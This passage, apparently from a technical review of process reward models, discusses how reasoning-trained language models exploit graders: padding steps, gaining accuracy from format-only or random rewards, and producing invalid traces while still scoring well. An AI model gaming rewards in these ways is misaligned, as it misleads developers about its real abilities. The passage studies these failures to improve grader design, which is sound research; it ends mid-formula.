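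Two features of this reward would have blocked the exploits in the earlier experiments. Each solution received a single reward, so adding steps did not in itself increase it, and the reward was zero if the solution lacked a properly marked answer or continued after it. Rahman and colleagues also tested a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps marked correct. That version would still reward some padding, because harmless extra steps raise that share.

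He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, prevented padding in another way. They merged neighboring steps with the same verdict into one unit and rewarded the unit once, so ten correct steps in a row received no more reward than one. In a solution with the right answer, each correct unit added a fixed amount to the reward and each incorrect unit subtracted the same amount. Inserting an error to start a new correct unit didn't raise the total, because the penalty for the error canceled the extra reward.

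The step rewards also grew with how often the policy solved the problem, so the final answer mattered most when it rarely succeeded. In solutions with wrong answers, the method penalized only the reasoning used in the final response, not other ideas the policy had explored. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose by 4 to 7 points for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, a larger gain than with outcome rewards alone. The test has only 30 problems, so 7 points is about two problems.

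Another approach limits the comparisons a PRM can influence. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) centers the PRM's scores for wrong solutions, which removes its general bias towards them. If two wrong solutions score 0.9 and 0.7, for example, centering turns the scores into 0.1 and −0.1. The PRM can still score one wrong solution above the other, but fluency can't increase the average score of wrong solutions. This method raised accuracy on several sets of problems.

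The quality of the PRM still matters under such restrictions. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* used step scores only when every solution in a group was wrong, and otherwise used the normal outcome reward. It applied this rule to every PRM tested. One left the policy worse than before training, and three others did worse than outcome rewards alone. Only the paper's own PRM clearly improved on outcome rewards, and the policy trained with it scored 2.1% higher on average than the one trained with Qwen's PRM. This success is encouraging because a preference for style should do the most damage when a PRM ranks wrong solutions.

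Mixing process and outcome rewards isn't always best. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared five rewards for training a small model to solve grade-school problems. Accuracy was 63.7% with process rewards alone, 53.8% with outcome rewards alone and 57.4% with equal weights. A mixture with only 10% process reward reached 49.3%, less than either reward alone. There is no obvious reason why a little process reward would hurt when a lot helps, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

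The design of the reward explains more of the difference between the successes and the failures than the size of the grader does, since Qwen's PRM was much larger than the policy that collapsed when trained against it. The most successful runs limited what a policy could gain by adding steps, and most of them also ensured that it still answered the question, using either correct answers or a check for a complete solution. The problems were also not too hard for the policy. These results show that the policies had better ways to earn the reward, or fewer ways to exploit it, but not that the PRMs had stopped responding to format.

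### Do process rewards narrow the range of methods?

A policy could become more accurate while abandoning valid but unusual methods. The theory predicts this if the grader scores familiar methods even slightly higher. Developers have worried about this too. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided human reasoning examples in its first model partly because they might limit exploration, and He and colleagues warn that too much process reward could discourage trial and error.

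Nobody appears to have measured the effect directly, by counting the distinct valid methods a policy uses after training with and without a PRM. The closest evidence is about entropy, which measures how unpredictable the policy's choice of each next word is. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained models to analyze data by writing and running code. After 200 steps, entropy had fallen to about 0.12 with outcome rewards alone but remained around 0.18 when process rewards were added. The share of problems the model solved at least once in three attempts rose only when process rewards were added.

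This suggests that process rewards don't always make a policy more uniform than outcome rewards do. Outcome rewards often reduce variety too, which makes them a less demanding baseline. In *Rewarding the Rare* (2026), entropy fell steadily during ordinary GRPO training in three model families. Evaluations therefore need to compare a policy trained with a PRM with one trained on answers, not only with the original model.

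Entropy also doesn't distinguish new methods from new wording. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates the two for valid solutions:

total entropy = entropy of methods + average entropy of wording within each method

Suppose one policy always uses the same method but has eight equally likely ways of writing it. Another uses four methods equally often, with two equally likely wordings for each. Both have a total entropy of 3 bits. For the first policy, all 3 bits come from wording, while for the second, 2 come from the choice of method and 1 from wording. A PRM could push a policy from the second state to the first without changing its total entropy.

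*Rewarding the Rare* tracks how many distinct solution ideas a policy covers. Researchers could get better measurements by applying a similar count to policies trained with a PRM, with correct answers, or with both. They would have to count only valid solutions, because otherwise a policy that makes many different mistakes would score high.

Success over repeated attempts can't replace this count, because it measures the range of problems a policy can solve rather than the range of methods it uses. Gao and colleagues found that their bounded step rewards increased the share of problems a policy could solve at least once in 16 attempts. But a policy that no longer used the cancelling squares of derivation B at all would still get full marks on this measure for the sum 1 + 3 + … + 99, as long as the textbook formula kept giving 2500.

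## Rewarding format alone

A reward can also depend only on how a model presents its answer, and not on its reasoning. In several experiments, such rewards raised accuracy on math problems, sometimes almost as much as a reward for correct answers. A rise in accuracy after training with a PRM therefore doesn't show that the PRM graded the substance of the reasoning.

### A reward for a boxed answer

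*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave a response 1 point if it contained a boxed answer (written with the LaTeX command \boxed{}) that an algebra program accepted as valid mathematics, and 0 otherwise. A box containing 3/2 or x² + 12y = 1 passes, while an empty box or one containing "x +* 2" fails. The paper also lists (0,1) as a failure, although it is an ordinary interval and (0,∞) passes.

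Under this rule, derivation C earns full reward for boxing its wrong answer, 2450, and derivation A earns nothing if it leaves 2500 unboxed. The rule at least doesn't penalize unusual methods, since derivation B earns as much as A when both box their answers.

A second version also rewards length. If x is the length of the response as a fraction of the maximum, the length reward is

1 − (1 − 2x)² for x up to 0.5

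1 − 2(2x − 1)² for x above 0.5

This gives 0.75 at a quarter of the maximum length, 1 at half, 0.5 at three quarters and −1 at the maximum. Without a valid box, the total reward can't be positive. The penalty for long responses matters because a response that hits the limit may stop before reaching an answer. When the researchers instead combined the reward for correct answers with one proportional to length, 52.9% of responses hit the limit by training step 54.

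Six models were trained with GRPO on about 17,000 competition problems. The table shows average accuracy on MATH500, the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC, a competition easier than the AIME.

| Model | Before training | Correct answers | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
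| Llama 3.1 8B with extra math training | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |

The format reward alone produced 91% of the gain from training with correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only 44% for Mathstral. Xin and colleagues emphasize that rewarding format and length together reaches at least 92% of the final accuracy from training with correct answers for every model. Final accuracy includes what the models could do before training. For the 72-billion-parameter model, format and length together reach 97% of the final accuracy but 78% of the gain.

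The cases where rewarding format and length beat rewarding correct answers are also weaker evidence than they seem. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a different set of problems, rewarding format and length led by 3.6 points on average, but the whole lead came from four AIME problems.

### Where the two curves part

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format reward and the reward for correct answers produced nearly the same accuracy for about 15 training steps. Roughly 85% of the total improvement came in this period. The model trained on format alone barely improved further, even after 100 steps.

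The plateau probably occurs because GRPO compares responses within a group, here of eight, and a group whose rewards are all equal gives no training signal. The untrained model wrote a valid box in 87.3% of its responses to MATH500. If failures were independent, all eight responses would pass in 34% of groups. After training on format, 96.3% of responses passed, so that would rise to about 74% of groups. Rewards for correct answers or for length still differ between responses at that point.

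### Random and incorrect rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a format reward with rewards that should be even less useful. The format reward required only a box with something in it. The random reward was decided by a coin toss, and the incorrect reward went only to responses that matched a chosen wrong answer. A fourth reward treated the model's most common answer as correct. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, which was 49.4% before training. The figures for step 300 come from the reported gains.

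| Reward | After 150 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Most common answer | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Chosen wrong answer | 73.6% | 73.5% |
| Boxed answer | 71.4% | 63.2% |
| Random | 65.0% | 70.8% |

After 300 steps, the format reward looks worse than a random reward, but it was well ahead at step 150 and then lost about eight points. The ranking of these rewards therefore depends on when training stops.

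Shao and colleagues point out that many of the wrong answers that earned the incorrect reward were close to the right ones, so the reward could still favor mostly sound reasoning. It also required an answer that the checking program could find, which makes it partly a format reward.

The results depended heavily on the model family. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with the format and incorrect rewards, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the format, incorrect and random rewards. The experiments in which PRM step scores alone worked about as well as correct answers used Qwen models, so without a comparison run on format or random rewards, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement needed a PRM. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a routine control.

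### Three explanations

Researchers have offered three main explanations for these gains, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | For a model that lacks the skill | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation: the model learns to write its answer where a program can read it | No gain, because a readable wrong answer is still wrong | The gain should disappear when a more flexible program reads the same responses |
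| Elicitation: training draws out a skill the model already had | No gain | The gain should remain with flexible reading and on new problems |
| Contamination: the model saw the test problems in its original training | A possible gain on leaked problems | The gain should disappear on new problems |

More than one of these can be true of the same model. For example, a model might have memorized a leaked solution but start to use it only after it has learned to finish its answers properly.

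### How much is presentation?

Xin and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the accuracy gain came from better formatting. With randomly sampled responses to MATH500, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 61.7% right and put 87.3% in a valid format. If only validly formatted answers could count as right, about 71% of those answers were right. Training on format raised the valid share to 96.3%. If the newly valid answers were right equally often, accuracy would rise to 68.1%, compared with the measured 70.1%. Formatting could therefore account for 6.4 of the 8.4 points gained. The same calculation for training on correct answers gives 5.4 of 12.3 points, which is less than half.

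The starting score depends on how researchers measure it. The same untrained model scored 50.8% on MATH500 when it always chose the most likely next word, the setting used for the table of six models. Measured from that score, format training appears to add about 22 points instead of 8. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized evaluations. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores than those evaluations did, and some trained models scored worse than the original models did when measured properly. Some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, which makes the comparison stricter, but a method meant to improve reasoning should arguably raise scores more than a better prompt does.

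Prompts can have large effects on scores. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the official chat template, which separates the user's message from the reply with markers, greatly lowered the scores of Qwen's base models. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the template.

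*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested the effect of presentation by scoring the same responses in different ways. The responses came from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and a version trained on correct answers to math problems. On multiple-choice questions from other subjects, programs from public code measured an average gain of 22.5 points from this training. A program that also accepted answers stated in the text measured a gain of only 4.0 points, so 82% of the original gain came from where the models wrote their answers. When language models read the responses instead, the figure was 77%.

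On ordinary math problems, by contrast, both the base models and the trained ones boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers, so format produced almost no gain under programs that looked only for a box. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, format accounted for 2.1% of the gain on multiple-choice questions, with an uncertainty range of −18.5% to 19.9%. Format therefore can't explain gains in mathematics in general, but it can account for most of the gain when the base model doesn't reliably use the expected format. Lyu also describes a 2026 experiment by Chang and colleagues that used the same kind of task as in training. Most of the gain under a strict scorer came from answers that a lenient scorer already accepted.

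### Problems the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues tested for contamination by showing models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's completion rate fell to zero on a set of problems released after the model.

The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 operations. Rewarding answers for being closer to the true value steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. The researchers conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the success of spurious rewards on MATH500.

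The leak is well documented, but this conclusion goes too far. Training may have no better strategy to draw out for long calculations with decimals, in which case we'd expect little improvement from random rewards under elicitation too. Wu and colleagues also didn't test a reward for format alone. Xin and colleagues did, and it raised average accuracy from 5.2% to 14.6% on three sets of problems that showed almost no sign of leaking. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 16.3%. The sets are small, and better presentation could explain part of the rise, but memorized answers can't explain much of it.

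*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the models' internals for evidence that spurious rewards activate memorized answers. However, it assumes that any question a model gets wrong before training and right afterwards was leaked, which rules out the other two explanations from the start.

### Drawing out a skill

Shao and colleagues identified one skill that training seems to draw out. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses to MATH500, although it had no way to run the code and had to predict the output itself. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, and the others only 28.0%. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the others, but that doesn't fit the overall accuracy of 49.4%.)

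After 150 steps with the format reward, the model used code on 466 of the 500 problems. It had switched from words to code on 152 of them, and its accuracy on those rose from 23.7% to 78.3%. That increase accounts for about 83 of the 110 additional problems it solved.

Something else could have improved the answers at the same time, so the researchers also changed the use of code directly. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The format reward no longer helped when they gave it only to responses without Python. An OLMo model, by contrast, used code 98% of the time but was much more accurate when it reasoned in words, and the format reward helped it only when restricted in the same way.

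Code can't fully explain the gains, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that a Llama model that almost never used code also improved with spurious rewards, though only on two types of task. How a random reward can draw out any skill is still in dispute, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey, considers the question open. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how much training can change a word's probability in one update. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while one at 0.85 could in principle rise to 1.02, so the limit doesn't restrict it, because a probability can't exceed 1. Training therefore tends to reinforce existing habits. The format reward doesn't seem to need clipping, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached 55.0% when Xin and colleagues turned clipping off and rewarded format and length.

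### Models that lack the skill

A model can have a skill even if its starting score is low. DeepSeek-Math-7B solved 1.0% of MATH500 before training and 27.4% after being rewarded for format alone. Rewarding correct answers raised it to only 22.4%. The format reward contained no mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, came closer to testing models without the skill by using versions of one OLMo model saved at different points in its original training. They trained these versions on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized answers can't explain the results. The earliest versions barely improved even when rewarded for correct answers. Later versions improved when rewarded for correct answers but not much with random rewards. Only versions from the last stage, which used selected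 high-quality data, made large gains with random rewards. Two versions that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with rewards for correct answers.

This is what elicitation predicts, but the best runs overstate the effect of random rewards. In one test, a late version rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. Identifying the best run also requires knowing the correct answers. The experiment used random rewards, so it is only indirect evidence for the same conclusion about format rewards.

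Xin and colleagues claim more broadly that reinforcement learning activates existing knowledge rather than teaching anything new, even when it rewards correct answers. They note that the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts hardly changed. On MATH500, however, that share was already 94.0%, so it had little room to rise. On the 2024 AIME it rose from 63.3% to 73.3% with a reward for correct answers and to 66.7% with a reward for format alone, a gap of two problems between the two rewards. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with accurate rewards outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. A model may therefore learn something from a reward for correct answers that it can't learn from a format reward, though the untrained model might have done better with more than 16 attempts.

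### When a format reward lowers accuracy

The model in *DeepSeek-R1* tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so the developers added a format reward for the share of words in the target language. This made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

The language of a trace is only format to a grader, but it may affect which steps the model finds. When every solution in a group has the right answer, the language reward alone determines which solutions become more likely, even if the model solves such problems more reliably when it mixes languages.

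Later evidence also suggests that restricting the language can hurt performance. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, gave a Qwen model grade-school problems in several languages. It often did better when it could choose its response language than when it had to use English. They then trained the Qwen model and a Llama model in two ways. The first method used only English responses. The second used groups of five responses, four of which had to be in randomly chosen languages while the fifth could be in any language. On English questions, the Qwen model's average accuracy across four benchmarks was 66.8% with English-only training and 70.6% with mixed-language training. For the Llama model, the averages were 46.9% and 48.6%.

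These results don't measure how much DeepSeek's language reward lowers performance. The mixed-language method forced the models to use different languages instead of allowing it, so the benefit may come from the added variety in training. A closer test would train the same model twice, once with the language reward and once without it, and let the model choose its language freely in the second run.

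## Training on reasoning with the right form and wrong content

Unlike a format reward, which contains no information about how to reason, traces written by another model contain plenty. Researchers can damage that information selectively, for example by randomizing the numbers but keeping the steps in order. Models trained on such flawed traces have often learned nearly as much as models trained on correct ones. But most of the flawed traces kept much of their substance, so these results are weak evidence that only the form of reasoning matters.

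### Learning by imitation

In imitation training, a model (the student) learns to reproduce traces that another model (the teacher) has written. If a trace consists of the tokens y₁ to y_N, the loss is

−log p(y₁) − log p(y₂) − … − log p(y_N)

where p(y_t) is the probability the student gives to token t after the question and all the earlier tokens. The procedure uses no grader, and a wrong token counts as much as a right one. Developers therefore usually discard traces with wrong answers before training.

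Derivation C, which uses the textbook formula but miscounts the terms, is an example of what they may be discarding. Its count of 49 terms is wrong, and so is the resulting sum of 2450. But C correctly treats the series as arithmetic, uses a suitable formula and substitutes into it correctly, which is most of what a student needs for derivation A. *Shape of Thought* (2025) makes the general point that a wrong final answer doesn't imply incorrect reasoning.

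*Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (2025) gives some evidence for this. It took wrong-answer traces from a small reasoning model and estimated, at several points in each, how likely the model was to answer correctly if it stopped reasoning there. In a fair number of traces, the chance was high at some point. But the analysis used the highest estimate from each trace, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

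### Wrong numbers and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, compared many ways of damaging the reasoning traces used to train a model. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, on 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training with edited versions of those traces, and once with an equal number of traces that had wrong answers. To edit whole steps, they first had a language model split each trace where the reasoning changed direction, for example to check a result or try another approach. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of math problems.

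| Training traces | Share changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 56.7% |
| Correct and unedited | – | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | – | 63.1% |
| Digits replaced at random | 20% / 50% / 70% / 100% | 64.5% / 64.2% / 62.0% / 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 20% / 50% / 100% | 62.3% / 65.9% / 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 33% / 67% / 100% | 62.3% / 57.2% / 56.1% |
| Steps deleted | 33% / 67% / 100% | 62.3% / 53.5% / 49.5% |
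| Steps replaced with steps from other traces | 33% / 67% / 100% | 63.7% / 52.0% / 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a long trace matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. "Minimal" is too strong, because training on correct traces added 9.6 points and training on traces with wrong answers added only 6.4, a third less. But a gap of about three points could be due to chance. Two of the four problem sets have only 30 and 40 problems, and removing half of the keywords gave a better result than removing a fifth, for no obvious reason.

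Results on the two larger sets support the general pattern that training on shuffled steps lowers accuracy more than training on wrong answers does. On MATH500, accuracy was 89.2% after training on correct traces, 88.6% after training on wrong answers and 81.8% after training on fully shuffled steps. On OlympiadBench, the figures were 58.5%, 56.1% and 49.1%.

The collapse when every digit was random also shows that content matters. It may have been so sudden because the right digit remains the most common one even when most digits are replaced. If 70% of the digits are replaced with random digits from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched and 7% by chance), while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A student that learned these frequencies and always wrote the most likely digit would still write the right one. When all the digits are random, each appears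 10% of the time, so the frequencies no longer favor the right digit. The real margin must be smaller than 37 to 7, because earlier corrupted numbers make the right digit harder to work out.

"Structure" in this experiment also covers more than format, because the order of steps is a matter of format only where the argument allows more than one order. Shuffling derivation B could put "everything cancels except 50²" before the squares that cancel, and that step would no longer follow from anything. Replacing steps can also break the argument, for example by putting combinatorics in the middle of a geometry solution. The students learned these faults. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of responses opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Students trained on replaced steps sometimes announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

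Removing keywords is the only clear change of format, and it did little harm. The main comparison is between two kinds of damage to substance, and broken connections between steps did more harm than errors within steps.

Deletion is slightly different because Li and colleagues edited only the exploratory part of each trace, so deleting every step still left a correct, explained final solution. After training on these solutions, accuracy was 49.5%, lower than before training. They infer that student models need examples of running into errors and recovering from them. The shorter training text may also have lowered accuracy, because these models wrote much shorter responses.

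### Training only on wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested training on wrong answers at a larger scale. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 math problems. Sorting these by final answer gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. They then trained four student models on each set. The table shows the students' average accuracy on five math benchmarks after training with the standard loss.

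| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across these runs and a second set with a different loss, students trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. Their gain from training, which is the fairer comparison, was 94.7% as large. The Llama model did worst in the table, with 79% of the gain it got from correct traces.

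Yu and colleagues explain this with what they call the Behavioral Hypothesis. On this view, imitation mainly teaches a student to organize knowledge it already has, by breaking a problem into parts and carrying a derivation through to the end, and the particular facts in the traces matter less. They ran several controls:

- They tested students on the training problems themselves. Qwen3-4B-Base, which had solved about 13% of them, solved 34.6% after training on incorrect traces and 36.4% after training on correct ones. It had evidently not memorized the wrong answers.
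- They trained two larger students only on problems the students could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. Accuracy on other problems rose about as much as it did after training on 3,000 random problems.
- They changed the teacher and the subject. With traces by a Gemma model, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 38.5% from correct traces and 38.4% from incorrect ones. With long exploratory traces the figures were 46.5% and 44.4%, and with science questions 44.6% and 43.7%.

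The incorrect traces were often nearly right. One problem asks for the product 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004. Each factor has the form (n + 1)/n, with n running from 1 to 501, so almost everything cancels, leaving 502. The incorrect trace runs n from 2 to 502 and gets 503/2. Like derivation C, it applies a sound method to an incorrect count. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their incorrect traces are like this, and that the result applies to local errors rather than to a complete breakdown of reasoning.

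The two sets of traces differ in more than correctness. The incorrect set leans towards harder problems, because those produce mostly incorrect traces, and it is also 16% larger. Either difference could have offset some of the harm from the errors. Pairing one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem would remove both differences.

Part of the shared gain may have little to do with reasoning. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 19.1% of the problems in a typical attempt but 62.8% at least once in 16 attempts. After training, the 16-attempt figure was 69.6% with correct traces and 69.5% with incorrect ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from more reliably solving problems that the student could already solve occasionally. The Behavioral Hypothesis predicts this, but so does the simpler idea that the student learned to finish its answers in a readable form, as models do when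 trained on format rewards. The student would learn that equally well from either set of traces, so the results would overstate how similar the two sets are for teaching reasoning.

Yu and colleagues also found that incorrect traces helped when correct ones were scarce. The smallest student scored 20.4% after training on 512 correct traces, and 26.4% with five incorrect traces added for each correct one. The mixture contained six times as much text, so the result shows that adding incorrect traces is better than adding none, but it doesn't show whether they work as well as additional correct ones.

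### Correct traces that teach badly

A correct answer doesn't guarantee a useful training trace either. In *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied traces that continue after establishing the answer. A language model marked the unnecessary text at the end of correct traces for 4,780 problems, and the researchers deleted that text and left the rest unchanged. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama student on the shortened traces instead of the originals raised its average accuracy from 36.3% to 45.7% with one teacher and from 41.1% to 49.8% with another. A stronger math model gained only about two points.

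Shorter text alone can't explain this. The Llama student scored 49.3% with cuts chosen by a small model trained to find the cutting point, but 29.0% with random cuts of the same average length. Random cuts can remove steps the argument needs. For this student, deleting superfluous text from correct traces made a bigger difference than the choice between correct and incorrect traces did in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. A trace's value as training material is therefore a poor measure of its validity.

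### Mazes, where a program can check every step

Checking a long trace in ordinary language is slow and leaves room for dispute. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, using traces from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it has reached and repeatedly explores the one with the lowest g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal ignoring walls. The trace records every cell that A* adds to the list or explores, so a program can replay it to find any illegal move. *Beyond A\** (2024) had already trained models on such traces for mazes and box-pushing puzzles.

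Valmeekam and colleagues trained one model on mazes with correct traces and another on the same mazes with swapped traces. Each swapped trace was a proper A* search of a different maze, followed by the correct path for the given maze. They trained a third model on only mazes and paths. These models had about 380 million parameters and no earlier training. In a smaller experiment, the researchers repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained language model, using traces written as English sentences. All the training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved.

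| Test mazes | New model: paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces | Qwen3-8B: paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Depth-first (no loops) | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Drunkard's walk (caves) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
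| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

Models trained from scratch on swapped traces, which were irrelevant to the maze being solved, did as well as models trained on correct traces and far better than models trained without traces. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace; it described a search of some other maze and then gave the right path. When the training mazes had randomly placed walls, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1% of such mazes, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces.

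The swapped traces still show how cells connect and how a search spreads across a grid, so they are not pure form. They also give the network many more tokens to process before it outputs a path. Training on random tokens of the same length would help separate these two explanations.

Qwen3-8B did better on four of the five types of maze when trained on correct traces than when trained on swapped traces or on paths alone, without traces. On depth-first mazes the advantage was more than 20 points. Swapped traces were no better than paths alone on four of the five types. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with their others because swapped traces lifted the model far above its untrained score of 1.3% on Wilson mazes, but training on paths alone did too. The claim that a trace's meaning is unimportant therefore holds for the small models but looks doubtful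 for the pretrained one, which is closer to the models that developers train with process supervision.

The researchers also took the model trained on correct, unswapped traces of mazes with random walls and rewarded it for correct paths. Its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper that discusses these experiments, warns against assuming that reinforcement learning on outcomes makes traces more valid.

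### What a grader still has to catch

A grader still can't ignore flaws, despite these results. Imitation roughly reproduces how often each error appears in the training data. If 4 of 16 traces miscount the terms of the sum as 49, a student that imitates them perfectly will make that error a quarter of the time. Errors that differ from trace to trace do even less harm, because each one is rare. But in reinforcement learning, a grader that scores the wrong count slightly above the correct one can make the wrong count the policy's usual answer.

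Training a student on C may help nearly as much as training it on A, but a grader choosing between them has to pick A. The studies with language models also measured success by final answers, which doesn't help with proofs. That measure can be very misleading, since one of the maze models solved over 80% of its mazes without producing a single valid trace.

### Where the answer text sits

Researchers also corrupt finished traces to find out which steps a model relies on. They alter some steps, give the model the question and the altered trace, and ask for the answer. If accuracy falls, they conclude that the altered steps mattered. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that this test can instead detect where the answer appears. Many benchmark traces end with a line such as "The answer is 24". If the corruption adds 1 to each number, the line becomes "The answer is 25", and a model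 that copies it will be wrong whatever the earlier steps contributed.

With intact traces for grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-3B answered 97% correctly. Corrupting the first or middle third of the steps made almost no difference, but corrupting the last third reduced accuracy to 21%. Garcia then removed only the answer line. Without that line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76, from 96% to 92%, and corrupting the middle third had the largest effect, a drop of 6.3 points.

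A further experiment varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table shows how often the same model gave the correct answer.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Garcia emphasizes that a correct answer line almost fully makes up for bad reasoning, but reasoning still had a large effect, 38 points, when the answer line was wrong (right-hand column). When the answer line was correct, the model could copy it without relying much on the reasoning, so the left-hand column couldn't show much of an effect.

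The answer's position also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the trace and 2% when it came in a header before the question. Larger models were harder to mislead, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the wrong answer 1% of the time.

The steps may still be useful to a model while it is writing them. When Garcia interrupted the two smaller Qwen models after the first step of their own traces, they could give fewer than 5% of the answers they eventually got right. Corruption tests instead measure how a model reads a finished trace. For these tests, Garcia recommends measuring accuracy without any trace, recording where the answer appears, and corrupting each part of the trace in turn. Repeating the test with the answer line removed then shows how much of the effect came from that line.

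Garcia also suggests that PRMs may reward steps for agreeing with the answer text rather than for helping to reach it, but did not test any. An answer line at the end of a trace cannot affect a PRM's scores for earlier steps, but it can decide the score of the whole trace under some aggregation rules, such as taking the last score. Monte Carlo labels are more vulnerable to this problem, since a step that already states the right answer passes easily, as derivation D does.

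Garcia's two-by-two design would also work for testing graders. Derivation A could end with C's answer, 2450, and derivation C with A's answer, 2500. A PRM that grades substance should mark only the last step of the altered A wrong, and every step of the altered C from the miscount onwards, even though its final answer is correct.

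## Attempts to make graders weigh substance

Researchers have tried to make graders weigh substance by correcting their scores, changing how they are trained, and making them write out their checks. A change can look successful just because it makes a grader stricter or more lenient, as when feedback led GPT-5-mini to accept more steps without finding more errors. Tests therefore need to measure both how often a grader accepts flawed steps and how often it rejects sound ones.

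### Subtracting the effect of length

CoLD adds a small second model, called the bias estimator, which learns how much of a step's score comes from its length and wordiness. Zheng and colleagues calculate the corrected score as

r* = r × B − c × B − α × ℓ

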